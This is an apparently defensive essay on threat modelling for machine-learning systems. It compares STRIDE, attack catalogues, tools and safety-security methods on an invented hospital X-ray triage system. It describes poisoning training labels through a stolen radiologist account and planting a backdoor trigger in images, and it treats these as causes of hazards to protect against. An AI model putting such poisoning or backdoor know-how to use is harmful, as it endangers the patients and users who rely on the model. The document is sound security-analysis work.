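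### A backdoor in the triage system

The paper's detailed example is a backdoor in an image classifier that screens advertisements. The adversary has to get the trigger into some of the training images labelled as harmless, and later show the finished classifier an advertisement containing the trigger. The attack fails if the adversary can't tamper with the training data, or can't afford the advertising space needed to use the backdoor.

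An adversary can corrupt the training data by adding the trigger to a public dataset that the victim will use, or by altering images during collection or in storage. In both cases the changes must be limited, because people may look at the data. Someone who has compromised the software that varies images during training can make arbitrary changes, because developers rarely save or review those temporary copies. The least demanding method is to send innocent-looking data into a collection or retraining pipeline, which requires only the ability to contribute data. The library entry therefore lists two required capabilities, contributing to the training dataset and making limited changes to the inputs.

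Part of the triage system's footprint might look like this, again as an illustration.

| Asset | Capability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Contribute | Found: false reports through flow 6 (T10) |
| Training dataset behind the hub's weights | Make arbitrary changes | Assumed, until the vendor has a reason to rule it out |
| Input X-ray | Make limited changes | Found: an object in the scanner's field of view |
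| Input X-ray | Make arbitrary changes | Found: write access to the image archive (T13) |

A backdoor is in scope because T10 supplies the false labels it needs and an object on the patient's chest supplies the trigger. An urgent X-ray with the object in it then gets a low score. None of the 15 threats covers this attack, since T10 includes only the false labels and the object isn't on the merged list. The team can record the combination as a route under T10, which keeps the list at 15 and makes the connection visible.

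The table also shows that stopping T10 isn't enough. The hub's weights could already contain a backdoor (T3), and the same object could trigger it.

A match still only justifies a closer look, for three reasons that the triage system illustrates. First, the library treats the dataset as one asset, but T10 gives control of the labels and not the images, so the intruder would also need X-rays that already show the object, or an accomplice who wears it to be scanned. Second, the entry gives no quantity, so a few false reports among thousands count as "contribute" even if they have no effect on the model. Third, the condition allows different adversaries to satisfy different needs, so a stranger with a stolen password and a patient with a metal pendant produce a match even if they have never met. The Intel researchers tell teams to distinguish adversaries when they record capabilities, but the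 published matching procedure doesn't check that one adversary or group holds all the required capabilities.

### Does this escape the catalogue?

The Intel researchers present their method as an answer to what they call the top-down use of frameworks such as ATLAS, in which a team takes a published attack and asks, step by step, how it could happen in its own product. They argue that this requires the team to see into every part of the development and deployment pipeline, including parts that belong to suppliers, and to review the product again for each new attack. They also argue that an engineer who has just found a flaw can't easily tell which attacks it makes possible.

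Their remedy for the last problem is the best argument for the method. In their example, a hardware expert who knows little about AI finds that a fault lets an adversary briefly change a model's weights while it runs. The expert records that as a capability, and the library shows that it can lead to evasion, so no one person has to understand both the hardware fault and the attack on the model.

The larger claim, that the method scales where catalogues don't, is weaker than it looks because the attack library is itself a catalogue. Someone has to find each attack, work out its minimum requirements and add it to the library. The comparison will miss any attack that nobody has added, however complete the footprint is. The library was also still being built when the paper appeared.

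The team saves work because it doesn't have to study the product again for each new catalogue entry. Keeping the marks and reasons from an earlier lookup already provides part of this benefit. The standard vocabulary also lets a program or a newcomer do the comparison without relying on somebody who remembers the design.

The method doesn't replace the walk either, because its footprint comes from the team's existing security analysis. A team would record "contribute" against the training dataset only if it had noticed that the hospital's reports become labels. The catalogues missed T7, T11 and T12, and a library of AI attacks probably would too.

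The Intel researchers demonstrate the method on a system that answers questions from a company's documents and on a coding assistant. They don't measure how many threats it finds, or how long it takes, compared with ATLAS. Their advice is more moderate than their argument. They recommend using both perspectives and adding what each attack requires to frameworks such as ATLAS, so that teams can work in either direction. That seems right, and it would save every team from writing its own library.

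### Putting the catalogue into the drawing tool

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe a free tool called ThreatFinderAI that does the lookup from the diagram. The user first names a key asset and the property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of customer data. Then the user draws the system in an ordinary diagram editor, with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets in addition to the usual arrows and trust boundaries. The symbols come from a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and each carries a label that a program can read, such as data, model or actor.

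The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and searches three catalogues for threats to them: ENISA's, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS. This works because von der Assen and colleagues have linked the entries in all three to the same asset categories and life-cycle stages. The user discards the threats that don't apply and adds the rest to the threat model. The tool then lists countermeasures and finally turns the user's estimates of losses into a range of financial risk.

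The filtering can be seen in the case of a law firm that wanted a language model to draft letters from client records. The tool found ten assets in the drawing, and choosing data confidentiality as the goal cut them to four. Six threats applied to the client information. The architect removed those that arise during development, because the firm wasn't going to train a model on its clients' data, which left three. The firm already knew about one of these, theft from the existing client database, so the analysis continued with the other two.

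That was probably fine for a law firm, but the same filters could cause harm in a hospital. If the triage team chose confidentiality as its goal, it would find the stolen images (T5) but could miss the altered X-ray (T13), which delays treatment, so it would also have to check the threats to integrity and availability. The life-cycle filter is even riskier because it invites the same mistake as OWASP's question about who trains the model, and the hospital would filter out poisoning through its own reports.

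The tool does encourage users to draw the right diagram. Von der Assen and colleagues tell them to include data collection even if they use a pretrained model and a supplier collects the data. A hospital that followed this advice would have to ask where the labels come from.

The tool makes it easier to consider many entries than a lookup by hand, and it ties each one to an asset in the drawing. It is unlikely to help at the sorter, where somebody still has to ask the STRIDE questions. The automatic match is also broad. It shows that data like this can be poisoned, but not that an attacker could do it with a radiologist's stolen password.

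### Joining STRIDE to ATT&CK

The most explicit example of doing the walk first comes from banking. *ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025) combines a STRIDE walk with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. It does not cover ML, but its method of combining the lists would also work with ATLAS.

One study runs Microsoft's threat modelling software over a data-flow diagram of a typical bank. Separately, it searches ATT&CK for groups that attack financial institutions and counts how many use each technique. Sixteen groups get users to open malicious files, and 15 use malicious email attachments.

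A table then maps each STRIDE category to one or more ATT&CK tactics, such as spoofing to initial access and credential access, and repudiation to defence evasion. An element that the walk marked for spoofing receives the common techniques for initial access and credential access. The analyst keeps the techniques used by more than a set number of groups, five in the example, and looks up defences for them in D3FEND.

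The connection is loose because it links categories rather than individual attacks. In Hasan and colleagues' example, a data store in a branch office's backup system is marked for spoofing, so malicious email attachments appear at the top of its list, even though a data store doesn't open email. An intruder might get in through an attachment and reach the backups later, but the table doesn't show that path, so the reader has to reconstruct it. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping can be subjective and that one technique may fit several categories.

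ISADM was tested on the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, in which intruders got in through malicious email, stole credentials for the SWIFT payment network and issued 35 false transfer orders worth $951 million. They stole about $81 million before they could be stopped. ISADM ranked the malicious file and the email attachment highest, and both were central to the theft.

This result is weaker than it sounds because Hasan and colleagues applied the method in hindsight, examining the mail server and the SWIFT server that they already knew the thieves had used. They also took their counts from recent editions of ATT&CK, which include APT38, a North Korean group they associate with attacks on SWIFT, so the theft may have contributed to the scores used to "predict" it. They compared the method with STRIDE alone and ATT&CK alone by arguing what each would have shown, without running a trial with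 separate teams. The comparison also doesn't address whether to do the walk or consult the catalogue first.

The scoring would work badly in a hospital because a technique that no known group has used scores zero, and slightly altered X-rays could easily fall into that category. Hasan and colleagues suggest multiplying the frequency by the impact, rated from 1 to 5, but the result would still be zero, so the threat would drop out however badly it could hurt a patient. A safety team that borrows the method should use the mapping from diagram to techniques but not the threshold, at least until it has traced each threat to its hazards.

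### Lists drafted by language models

A language model can also draft a threat list from a description of the system. The draft often mixes the two methods, because it follows STRIDE's categories and draws on catalogues in the model's training data. Grofsky (2025) built such a tool, AegisShield, for organisations that lack the staff to do threat modelling. It combines a description of the system, including details such as the industry and whether the system faces the internet, with recent vulnerability reports from public databases. An OpenAI model then writes 18 threats, three for each STRIDE category, and the tool links them to ATT&CK techniques.

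Grofsky compared the drafts with 243 threats that experts had written in 15 published case studies, from areas such as healthcare, energy and connected devices. He ran the tool 30 times on each case, which gave 8,100 drafted threats. A program compared each expert threat with 90 drafted ones and scored their similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical meaning. The average score over 21,870 pairs was 0.51. About 7% of the pairs (1,594) reached 0.7, which Grofsky took as a strong match.

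His main result is that the tool succeeded in 14 of the 15 cases. A run counted as successful if at least one of its 18 threats scored 0.7 or higher against any expert threat, and a case passed if significantly more than half its runs succeeded. A run could therefore miss all but one of the expert's threats and still succeed. The study shows that the tool usually writes at least one threat that an expert also wrote, but not how much of the expert's list it would find, which is what a hazard analyst would want to know.

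The drafts cover all six STRIDE categories, but only because the tool asks for three threats in each. The drafted threats were shorter than the experts', with a median of 13 words against 21, and slightly easier to read. Their most prominent terms included "vulnerability", "cloud" and "unauthorized access". One was just "Spoofed Fog Node". Grofsky also reports that the tool linked threats to ATT&CK techniques with a success rate of 85.4%. These links are useful for finding defences, but a threat can have a matching technique and still be impossible in the system being modelled.

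For the triage system, a draft would probably include a flooded inference service and stolen images. T10 would appear only if the description said that reports become labels, and a person who knows to mention this has already done the hard part of the walk. Without that fact, the model would have no basis for connecting a radiologist's password with next month's classifier.

That suggests using a model's draft like a catalogue, after the walk, so that the team has written its own list before anyone sees the model's. As with a catalogue entry, somebody then has to name the attacker, the route and the part of the diagram for each drafted threat, or strike it out.

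## Turning threats into causes of hazards

The merged list contains fifteen things an attacker could do to the triage system, but safety engineers work from hazards, and most entries don't include one. A longer list wouldn't help. In the experiment with the shoulder robot, Liebl and colleagues sorted the students' scenarios into threats to security and threats to privacy, with no group for the wearer's safety, although the robot monitors health. A manufacturer with 50 of these scenarios would still have to work out which could hurt somebody.

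### From threat to cause in three steps

1. State the threat's effect on the ML function. The output can be wrong, missing, late or disclosed to someone with no right to it.
2. Ask whether the rest of the system lets that effect reach a hazard.
3. If it does, record the threat as a cause of that hazard. If it doesn't, leave it in the security records and write down why.

The ML function in the first step is the whole job that the model helps to do. In the triage system, that job is to put urgent X-rays first, each under the right patient's name. If the team looks only at the classifier's score, T7, T8, T9 and T12 seem to have no effect, because the classifier scores the image correctly in all four.

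The second step takes the most work. Suppose malicious traffic floods the inference service (T4) and no scores arrive. If the sorter then lists X-rays in order of arrival and displays a warning, the radiologists know that the classifier is down and can work as they did before the hospital bought it. If the sorter keeps displaying its last list, new X-rays don't appear, and H3 occurs. The team should test the fallback before relying on it to rule out a threat.

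A wrong score is more likely to lead to H1 when the queue is long. On a quiet night the radiologists may read every X-ray within twenty minutes, so a patient whose urgent X-ray is at the bottom of the list comes to little harm. On a Monday morning, the X-rays at the bottom may wait four hours. For accidents, the team can consider how often the queue is that long. An attacker can choose a time when the queue is long, so the team should judge deliberate causes against the longest queue the hospital normally has.

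In the third step, the team should record each threat so that a safety engineer can follow the route without asking the security team. Threats from the lookup already have a sentence naming the attacker and the route, and threats from the walk need one too. The team then adds the hazard and any missing safeguard. For T10, it writes "Cause of H1" and "No process checks the labels at present."

### The fifteen threats, sorted

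Applied to the triage system, again as an illustration, the steps give this result.

| Threat | Effect | Where the team records it |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Poisoned training set | Wrong scores after the next retraining | Cause of H1 |
| T2 Altered weights in the registry | Wrong scores | Cause of H1 |
| T3 Backdoored weights from the hub | Wrong score when the trigger is in the image | Cause of H1 |
| T4 Flooded inference service | Late or missing scores | Cause of H3 |
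| T5 Stolen patient images | Disclosed images | Security records |
| T6 Exploited library in the inference service | Wrong, late or missing scores | Cause of H1 and H3 |
| T7 Image refiled under another patient | Right score, wrong patient | Cause of H2 |
| T8 Score altered on its way to the sorter | Wrong place in the queue | Cause of H1 |
| T9 Sorter blocked | Missing or stale worklist | Cause of H3 |
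| T10 False reports from a radiologist's account | Wrong scores after the next retraining | Cause of H1 |
| T11 No record of which model version gave a score | None alone | Security records, with a note under T2 |
| T12 Urgency threshold changed | Urgent X-rays lose their flag | Cause of H1 |
| T13 Slightly altered X-ray | Wrong score | Cause of H1 |
| T14 Model copied through queries | Disclosed behaviour of the model | Security records, with a note under T13 |
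| T15 Someone infers that a patient was in the training data | Disclosed fact about a patient | Security records |

Eleven of the fifteen threats can cause a hazard. T11 and T14 don't change the queue, but they make other attacks harder to detect because the missing records hide the effects of T2 and the copied model lets an attacker rehearse T13 without being detected. The notes include this for whoever ranks the security records.

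T5 and T15 threaten only confidentiality. This is less clear for T5, because stolen images might help somebody train a copy of the model. But the images don't show how this classifier scores them, so the thief would still need T14.

The system walk found ten of the eleven causes, missing only evasion (T13), and the catalogue lookup found six. These counts give equal weight to T12 (a clerk with an unauthorised setting) and T13 (an intruder with a tampered image), although the two may differ greatly in how many patients they delay and how soon anyone notices. A different invented hospital would also give different numbers.

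### The accidental twin

For each cause on the list, the team should ask whether the same failure could also happen by accident, without an attacker.

The accidental counterpart of T1 is a set of mislabelled reports. A radiologist may write "unchanged since Monday" about a patient whose lung is still collapsed. The program that turns reports into labels finds no mention of a collapsed lung and marks the image as routine. No one intended harm, but the next model learns the same error that a poisoner would have introduced.

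Some of the ordinary causes listed for H1 to H3 at the outset are also twins. The new scanner's dark images match T13, the wrong name picked from a menu matches T7, the full disk matches T9, and an administrator typing 0.8 instead of 0.6 when setting the threshold matches T12. All eleven causes have a twin of some kind. T3's twin is the weakest match, because a pretrained model can have a blind spot that nobody planted, but it would rarely depend on something as specific as a small white square.

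Checking whether a threat could also arise by accident is useful partly because the hazard analysis may not include the accidental cause. Label errors, for example, probably occur every month, whereas an attack on the labels may never happen. A team that starts by worrying about poisoning may therefore end up solving a more common problem.

Listing an attack and an accident as causes of the same hazard shows whether one safeguard is enough for both. Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 reports a month, of which 40 describe a collapsed lung, and a second radiologist rereads a random 5%. If 100 labels are wrong through carelessness, the second radiologist will see about five of them and can estimate the error rate. If an attacker falsifies 20 of the 40 collapsed-lung reports, half the examples of that condition are corrupted, but the second radiologist will see only about one, which will look like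 an ordinary mistake. Rereading every report for the few most urgent conditions would work against both.

The check finds only accidents that resemble a listed attack. Microsoft also warns about users who apply a system's outputs outside the context it was designed for. In the hospital, a ward doctor might take a low urgency score to mean that the patient is well. None of the fifteen threats resembles this mistake, so analysts still have to find it through ordinary hazard analysis.

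Some safety methods work in the other direction, from failures to the attacks that could cause them. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) reviews seven methods that combine safety and security analysis. Three of them begin with a fault tree. Where an attack could also cause a failure in the tree, the analyst attaches a tree of attacks through an OR gate, which means that either branch is enough to cause the failure. In a tree for H1, "wrong labels in the training set" would have mislabelled reports on one branch and T1 and T10 on the other.

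With one of the three, the extended component fault tree, analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. For H3, one set might consist of T9 and a broken alarm for stale worklists. The broken alarm has a probability, *P*, while an attack gets a rating, *R*. A set with both kinds of event keeps the two values as a pair, (*P*, *R*), so analysts don't have to multiply a failure probability by a guess about an adversary. A set with only one event is a single point of failure, which the designers should remove. If nothing else in the hospital would catch a low score, T13 alone is such a set for H1.

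The analyst can attach attacks only to failures already in the tree, so there may be no failure to attach T13 to. The system walk and the lookup don't have this limitation, since they produce threats before anyone matches them to failures.

### Starting from the hazard

The three conversion steps lead from a threat to a hazard. An analyst can also work backwards, starting from a hazard and asking who could cause it. Chockalingam and colleagues mention a cyber-attack in Lodz, Poland, that derailed four trams and injured twelve people. An analyst who starts from "a tram leaves the rails" needs to know how trams work, but can do much of the analysis without a threat catalogue.

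The question in Microsoft's 2019 guidance about how a product could harm customers starts the same way. In a fuller pass, the team writes down the conditions that would produce the hazard, lists everyone who could create each condition, including people with legitimate access, and asks what they might want.

For H1, an urgent X-ray waits too long in one of three conditions:

- The X-ray never reaches the worklist.
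- Its own score is too low.
- Other X-rays have scores that are too high.

T9 is one cause of the first condition, and most of the listed threats lead to the second. The third is easy to overlook because it involves no change to the urgent X-ray or its score.

In T16, ward staff raise other patients' scores. Suppose technicians put a small metal marker on the film holder when they X-ray a patient in bed. Patients who can't leave their beds tend to be sicker, so the classifier has learned to treat the marker as a sign of urgency. Some ward staff notice that X-rays with the marker get read sooner and begin to use it for their own patients.

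Neither list named T16. The staff alter no file and use no stolen password, so neither of the STRIDE prompts for the scanner leads to it. The catalogues cover evasion in general, including physical versions, but the team wrote its evasion entry (T13) about an intruder who lowers a score. The team came close to T16 when it considered an impatient patient who wanted a higher score, and it should have recorded that as a separate threat. The staff in T16 also don't fit the usual picture of an adversary, since they want to help their patients and may not realise that they are delaying other patients.

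T16 can also happen by accident. A technician may put the marker on every film out of habit, which pushes a whole ward's routine X-rays up the queue. Removing the marker from the image before scoring would address both deliberate and accidental marking, but a rule against misusing markers would do little to stop a technician who adds them out of habit.

Repeating this step for H2 and H3 yields only threats already on the list. The example now has sixteen threats, and twelve of them can cause a hazard.

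The backward pass can't find causes of a hazard that nobody has listed. If the team hasn't listed the disclosure of patients' information as a hazard, the pass won't lead it to T5 or T15. The pass also needs someone who knows the work, such as a technician or a radiologist, because a network engineer could analyse H1 without learning that technicians use markers.

### SAHARA and STPA-Sec

Car makers find hazards using a standard procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of the ISO 26262 safety standard. They rate each dangerous situation by severity, exposure (how often a vehicle is in that situation) and controllability (whether the driver could still avoid harm). Together, these ratings determine the situation's safety level. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) added STRIDE to this procedure in *SAHARA*, arguing that it is not acceptable to assume that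 safety systems in connected cars are immune to security risks.

Chockalingam and colleagues describe the method in five steps. The team carries out the HARA as usual, sets a safety goal for each hazard, and uses STRIDE to model the attacks on the system. It then rates each threat by its criticality and by the resources and know-how an attacker would need, and combines the ratings into a security level. Finally, it passes to the safety analysis only the threats that may violate a safety goal, which are those with a criticality above 2.

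That last step does the same job as the conversion steps, but with a number. In the triage system it would work well for T9, because a blocked worklist is obviously dangerous. T10 is harder to rate. A security analyst who reads "radiologist's password stolen" may think of a breach of privacy and give it a low criticality, and then no safety engineer will see it. The rating is reliable only if somebody has already traced the effect of the false reports through the retraining. T11 and T14 would also drop out, and the analysis would lose the information that they make T2 and T13 worse.

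The exposure rating needs care as well, because it suits accidents better than attackers, who can wait for a busy Monday.

Macher and colleagues analysed how security threats affect the safety analysis of automotive systems, so the evidence for SAHARA comes from its developers' own use of it. Their work shows that a STRIDE list can feed into a hazard analysis and change its results. To show how many deliberate causes the combination still misses, they would have needed a reference list drawn up by someone else. *strideSEA* (2025), which proposes a rival STRIDE-based approach, criticises SAHARA for being limited to cars, assessing impact only qualitatively, and not recommending any security controls. The limitation to cars matters least to a hospital, which can replace the automotive ratings with its own. The criticism about security controls is fair, though SAHARA does use its ratings to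 decide how many countermeasures each threat warrants.

STPA-Sec works backward from losses, as does STPA, the hazard-analysis method it extends. It treats hazards as problems of control rather than of unreliable parts. In the triage system, the sorter controls the order in which radiologists read. The analyst starts from the loss (a patient harmed by delay), identifies the hazard (H1), and then asks when the sorter's ranking would be dangerous and why it might rank that way. The answers would include false scores, which lead to T8 and T13, and scores that are right about the image but don't match the patient's need, which could lead to T16.

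Researchers from the Austrian Institute of Technology and Vienna University of Technology applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. Their paper, *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), reports several limitations of this security extension and proposes changes to it. One system is a small sample, but a trial by outside users on a real use case is a better test than a demonstration by the method's inventors.

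Later automotive methods combine the two directions. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) requires a finished STPA safety analysis before the security work begins, and then uses STRIDE to model threats. It takes each situation that STPA found could lead to a hazard and traces it to scenarios in which an intruder causes it. The safety functions from the STPA analysis become the assets to protect. According to the paper, a major benefit is that every threat can be traced to a safety result and back. A hospital can get some of this traceability by writing the hazard's number next to each threat.

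*SaSeVAL* (2021) combines the backward pass with a catalogue. The analyst picks a safety goal from the HARA, selects attacks from a threat library that could violate it, and describes how each attack would do so. These descriptions are used to plan security tests, which pass if the system's controls prevent the violation. For H1, the analyst would search the catalogue for anything that could delay an urgent X-ray. They would quickly find evasion and poisoning but probably not T16, unless the library had an entry for staff who game the ranking.

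The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* describes a HAZOP of an experimental self-driving vehicle. In a HAZOP, a team asks how each part or connection could deviate from what the designers intended. This study concentrated on the interfaces of ML components such as object detection, and found that security issues could pose credible threats to those components. The paper notes that the results might have differed for a more mature vehicle, since this one was built for research and met no automotive standard.

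The evidence for all these methods consists mostly of worked examples. The review by Chockalingam and colleagues included only methods that had been applied to a control system at least once. Of the seven it included, four had been applied in transport, two in power and utilities and one in the chemical industry. The review compares how the methods work and which stages of risk assessment they cover, but not how many causes each one finds. A hospital that adopts one of them would be relying on the procedure making sense, because no advantage has been measured.

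### A direct rating of harm

Some teams skip the conversion and rate each threat by the physical harm it could do. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a camera-based pedestrian-detection system whose intended uses include self-driving cars. The framework builds security into every stage of an ML system's life, and its threat analysis is a matrix of 16 diagram elements against the six STRIDE categories.

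Each of the 96 cells has a letter for likelihood and a colour for severity. Green means minor disruption. Yellow means that performance or data integrity suffers without direct physical harm or significant financial loss. Red means severe consequences such as human injury, substantial financial loss, or serious damage to infrastructure or reputation. Likelihood is high in six cells, medium in 42 and low in 48. Five of the six high ratings concern the outside source of the images or the flow that brings them in, and the sixth concerns denial of service against the deployed model.

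Unlike a plain STRIDE walkthrough, the matrix includes injury in the threat analysis from the start. A manager can also find its worst cells in a minute.

But a red cell doesn't identify the hazard. A detector can cause injuries by missing a pedestrian, so that the vehicle fails to brake, or by detecting one who isn't there, so that it brakes hard in fast traffic. Lowering the detector's threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common, so a team that knows only that tampering is "red" can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

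The rating also leaves out the rest of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues do trace some effects a long way, describing how an attack that cuts off the incoming images would stall one process after another, ending in "operational paralysis and potential safety hazards". The harm then depends on how the car responds. If it slows down and stops when the detector produces no output, the passengers are only delayed, but if it treats the missing output as an empty road, it could kill someone. The matrix has no column for the car's response, so whoever chose the colour had to assume one, and a later reader can't check the assumption.

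The colour definitions also cause problems. Red covers both injury and reputational damage, so a safety engineer has to recheck every red cell to find out which one applies. Yellow covers lost data integrity without direct physical harm, but in a pedestrian detector, harm usually begins with lost integrity. Two people could colour the same cell differently just because one traced the effects of a wrong output further than the other.

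The ratings also depend on who makes them. A security engineer rated likelihood, an architect rated the impact on the system, and an ML operations engineer estimated the operational consequences. None of the framework's eight roles is a safety engineer, although Zhang and colleagues say that the system must align with ISO 26262. Safety engineers, who know how a car behaves when its detector fails, would do a separate analysis under that standard and might reach different answers.

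A team that likes the matrix can keep it and add to every red or yellow cell the number of a hazard and a sentence on how the effect leads to that hazard. If a cell is red because of injury and nobody can name a hazard for it, either the colour is wrong or the hazard list is missing an entry.

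## What studies have measured about completeness

The counts from the triage system are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how much a real team would miss. Researchers have measured this, mostly by giving students a description of an ordinary software system and marking the threats they report. The usual measures are recall (the share of the threats on a reference list that an analysis found) and precision (the share of the reported threats that are correct). A team that reports three threats, all correct, for a system with thirty has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%.

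Recall matters more than precision in hazard identification, because nobody will look for a hazard's cause if the analysis misses that threat, whereas a wrong threat takes someone time to dismiss.

### STRIDE on a newspaper system

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Over three successive years, teams of three to five analysed a system that lets news publishers produce digital editions and sell advertising in them. They had about 50 pages of documentation, seven and a half hours of lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Projects counted for roughly half of their final grade.

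Each team drew a data-flow diagram and matched its elements to STRIDE's threat categories. It then searched for threats using 12 published threat trees, whose leaves are template threats for the analyst to check against the system. Two of the researchers marked the reports separately and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

In the first two years, when ten teams took part, precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Two teams raised the average recall, one by finding 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system and the other by finding 38 of 60. The other eight found between 8 and 22 each, a recall of 0.13 to 0.37. The best team also had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, so it may have been able to give each one more attention. Across all ten teams, though, the number of correct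 threats didn't correlate with diagram size.

The marking was lenient in one respect. The researchers counted a threat as found if the team had described it once, anywhere in the diagram, because teams used a shortcut from STRIDE's documentation and treated similar elements as one. Listing every threat at every element would have produced 214 threats on average. At the students' pace, a single analyst would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest.

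The students studied by Scandariato and colleagues missed most of the threats on the reference list. The list consisted of the leaves of the threat trees they were using, so a lack of information alone can't explain the omissions. Scandariato and colleagues checked the two categories with the most omissions for particular threats that everyone forgot, and found none. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams. The tree for denial of service has 20 leaves and the one for information disclosure has 16, and students overlooked almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found. A hospital team that keeps a long catalogue open during its walk could have the same problem.

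The students didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed. They rated the search for threats as normal in difficulty, and the teams that rated it harder tended to find more. The number of hours a team spent was unrelated to the number of correct threats it found.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and the students spent almost three times as long on the analysis. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, so they again missed about two thirds of the threats. Only one researcher marked these reports, and four teams are too few for a statistical conclusion.

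The third-year teams also gave some evidence that a STRIDE analysis helps people find missing requirements. Before the analysis, they wrote down the system's requirements for authentication and authorization. All of them neglected authentication and assumed that the system would know who its users were. After the analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for the system to prove its identity to customers. Scandariato and colleagues call this a preliminary observation.

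All of these results come from students and from one system. Scandariato and colleagues cite earlier work in which students performed about as well as professionals, but the tasks were selecting requirements and estimating lead times, not finding threats.

### Two variants and a replication

How analysts work through the diagram seems to make little difference to the number of correct threats they find. In 2018, Tuma and Scandariato compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction in an experiment with 110 students. According to Mbaka and Tuma, the per-element teams found an average of 14.3 correct threats with a precision of 0.62, and the per-interaction teams found 11.6 with a precision of 0.58. Recall differed significantly between the groups, but precision and the number of correct threats per hour did not.

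In Mbaka and Tuma's 2022 replication, 45 students, nearly all in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system in about two hours. The difference between the averages was small and in the opposite direction to the original study's.

| | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.6 |

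None of these differences was significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, within margins they had set, but couldn't show that they were. The replication therefore gives a team little help in choosing between the variants. It also left out recall, the only measure on which the original groups had differed.

The precision of 0.40 is much lower than the 0.81 for the newspaper system, but the conditions were very different. The earlier students worked in larger teams and had ten days. Mbaka and Tuma also rejected any threat that came without a description or an assumption, and some pairs submitted long lists of categories with neither. One pair had 63 incorrect entries, and two of the 22 pairs found no correct threats.

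### Professionals and high-priority threats

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed two teams of experienced threat analysts from the automotive industry. Both teams analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Three people used ordinary STRIDE per element. Four, one of them a trainee, used eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first marks the most important assets and security objectives on the diagram, then looks only for threats to those. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

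| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | |

Neither team reported an incorrect threat, but more than half of the STRIDE team's entries were too vague to be marked correct or incorrect. One of them read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team had worked out how someone could collect the same data, so its version was counted. Most of the vague entries were low priority.

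Only six threats appear on both lists, so the teams found 19 different correct threats between them (12 + 13 − 6). Each team missed about a third of these, although six of the seven people were experienced. The total of 19 excludes any threats that both teams missed.

A team can complete every cell of a walkthrough and still overlook an important threat. The STRIDE team sometimes looked in the right place but missed the threat. At one point where the eSTRIDE team found a threat, the STRIDE team had written "Repudiation is not a problem," perhaps because it spent less time discussing whether an attack was feasible. The STRIDE team also finished an hour early.

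Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding security threats that matter*, added a second industrial case. They again found that the two methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, and that people using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

The first case had only one team per method, and Tuma and colleagues suspect that some differences in how the teams worked came from the people and not the method. The priorities also came from vehicle security, so a hospital can't assume that high-priority threats are the ones that cause its hazards. Starting from assets would probably help the triage team if it ranked patient safety first, but it would do harm if the team decided early that radiology reports were unimportant, because the team would then skip flow 6 and the false reports that arrive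 through it (T10).

The hourly rates from these studies are closer together when expressed per person. Scandariato and colleagues counted person-hours and found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time to write them up. Tuma and colleagues timed whole teams, which found 3 threats per hour with STRIDE and 2.6 with eSTRIDE, or 1 and about 0.65 per person-hour. Mbaka and Tuma timed pairs, which found between 1.2 and 1.8 per person-hour. A team planning a walkthrough could allow about one person-hour for each correct threat and expect a large or well-protected system to take longer.

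### Whom catalogues help

The main evidence on catalogues comes from air traffic management. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) compared professionals who knew the field but not security, and had a catalogue, with security experts who had none. Both groups identified threats and safeguards of the same quality, so a catalogue may also help radiologists in a hospital without security staff.

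A fuller account of what appears to be the same trial came out in 2023 and is more cautious. Fifteen professionals worked alone for two days on a plan to run airport control towers remotely, with cameras in place of windows. Nine knew about security, and of these, five worked without a catalogue and four with one. The other six all had a catalogue. Independent specialists from industry rated each result from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Statistical tests comparing the six non-experts with a catalogue and the five security experts without one could show neither a difference nor an equivalence. With groups this small, a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that people perform alike.

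The result was clearer among the nine participants who already knew about security. Those with a catalogue received significantly better ratings, for both threats and safeguards, than those without. This comparison is also small, with four people in one group and five in the other, so it needs repeating, but it goes against the idea that catalogues are mainly for beginners.

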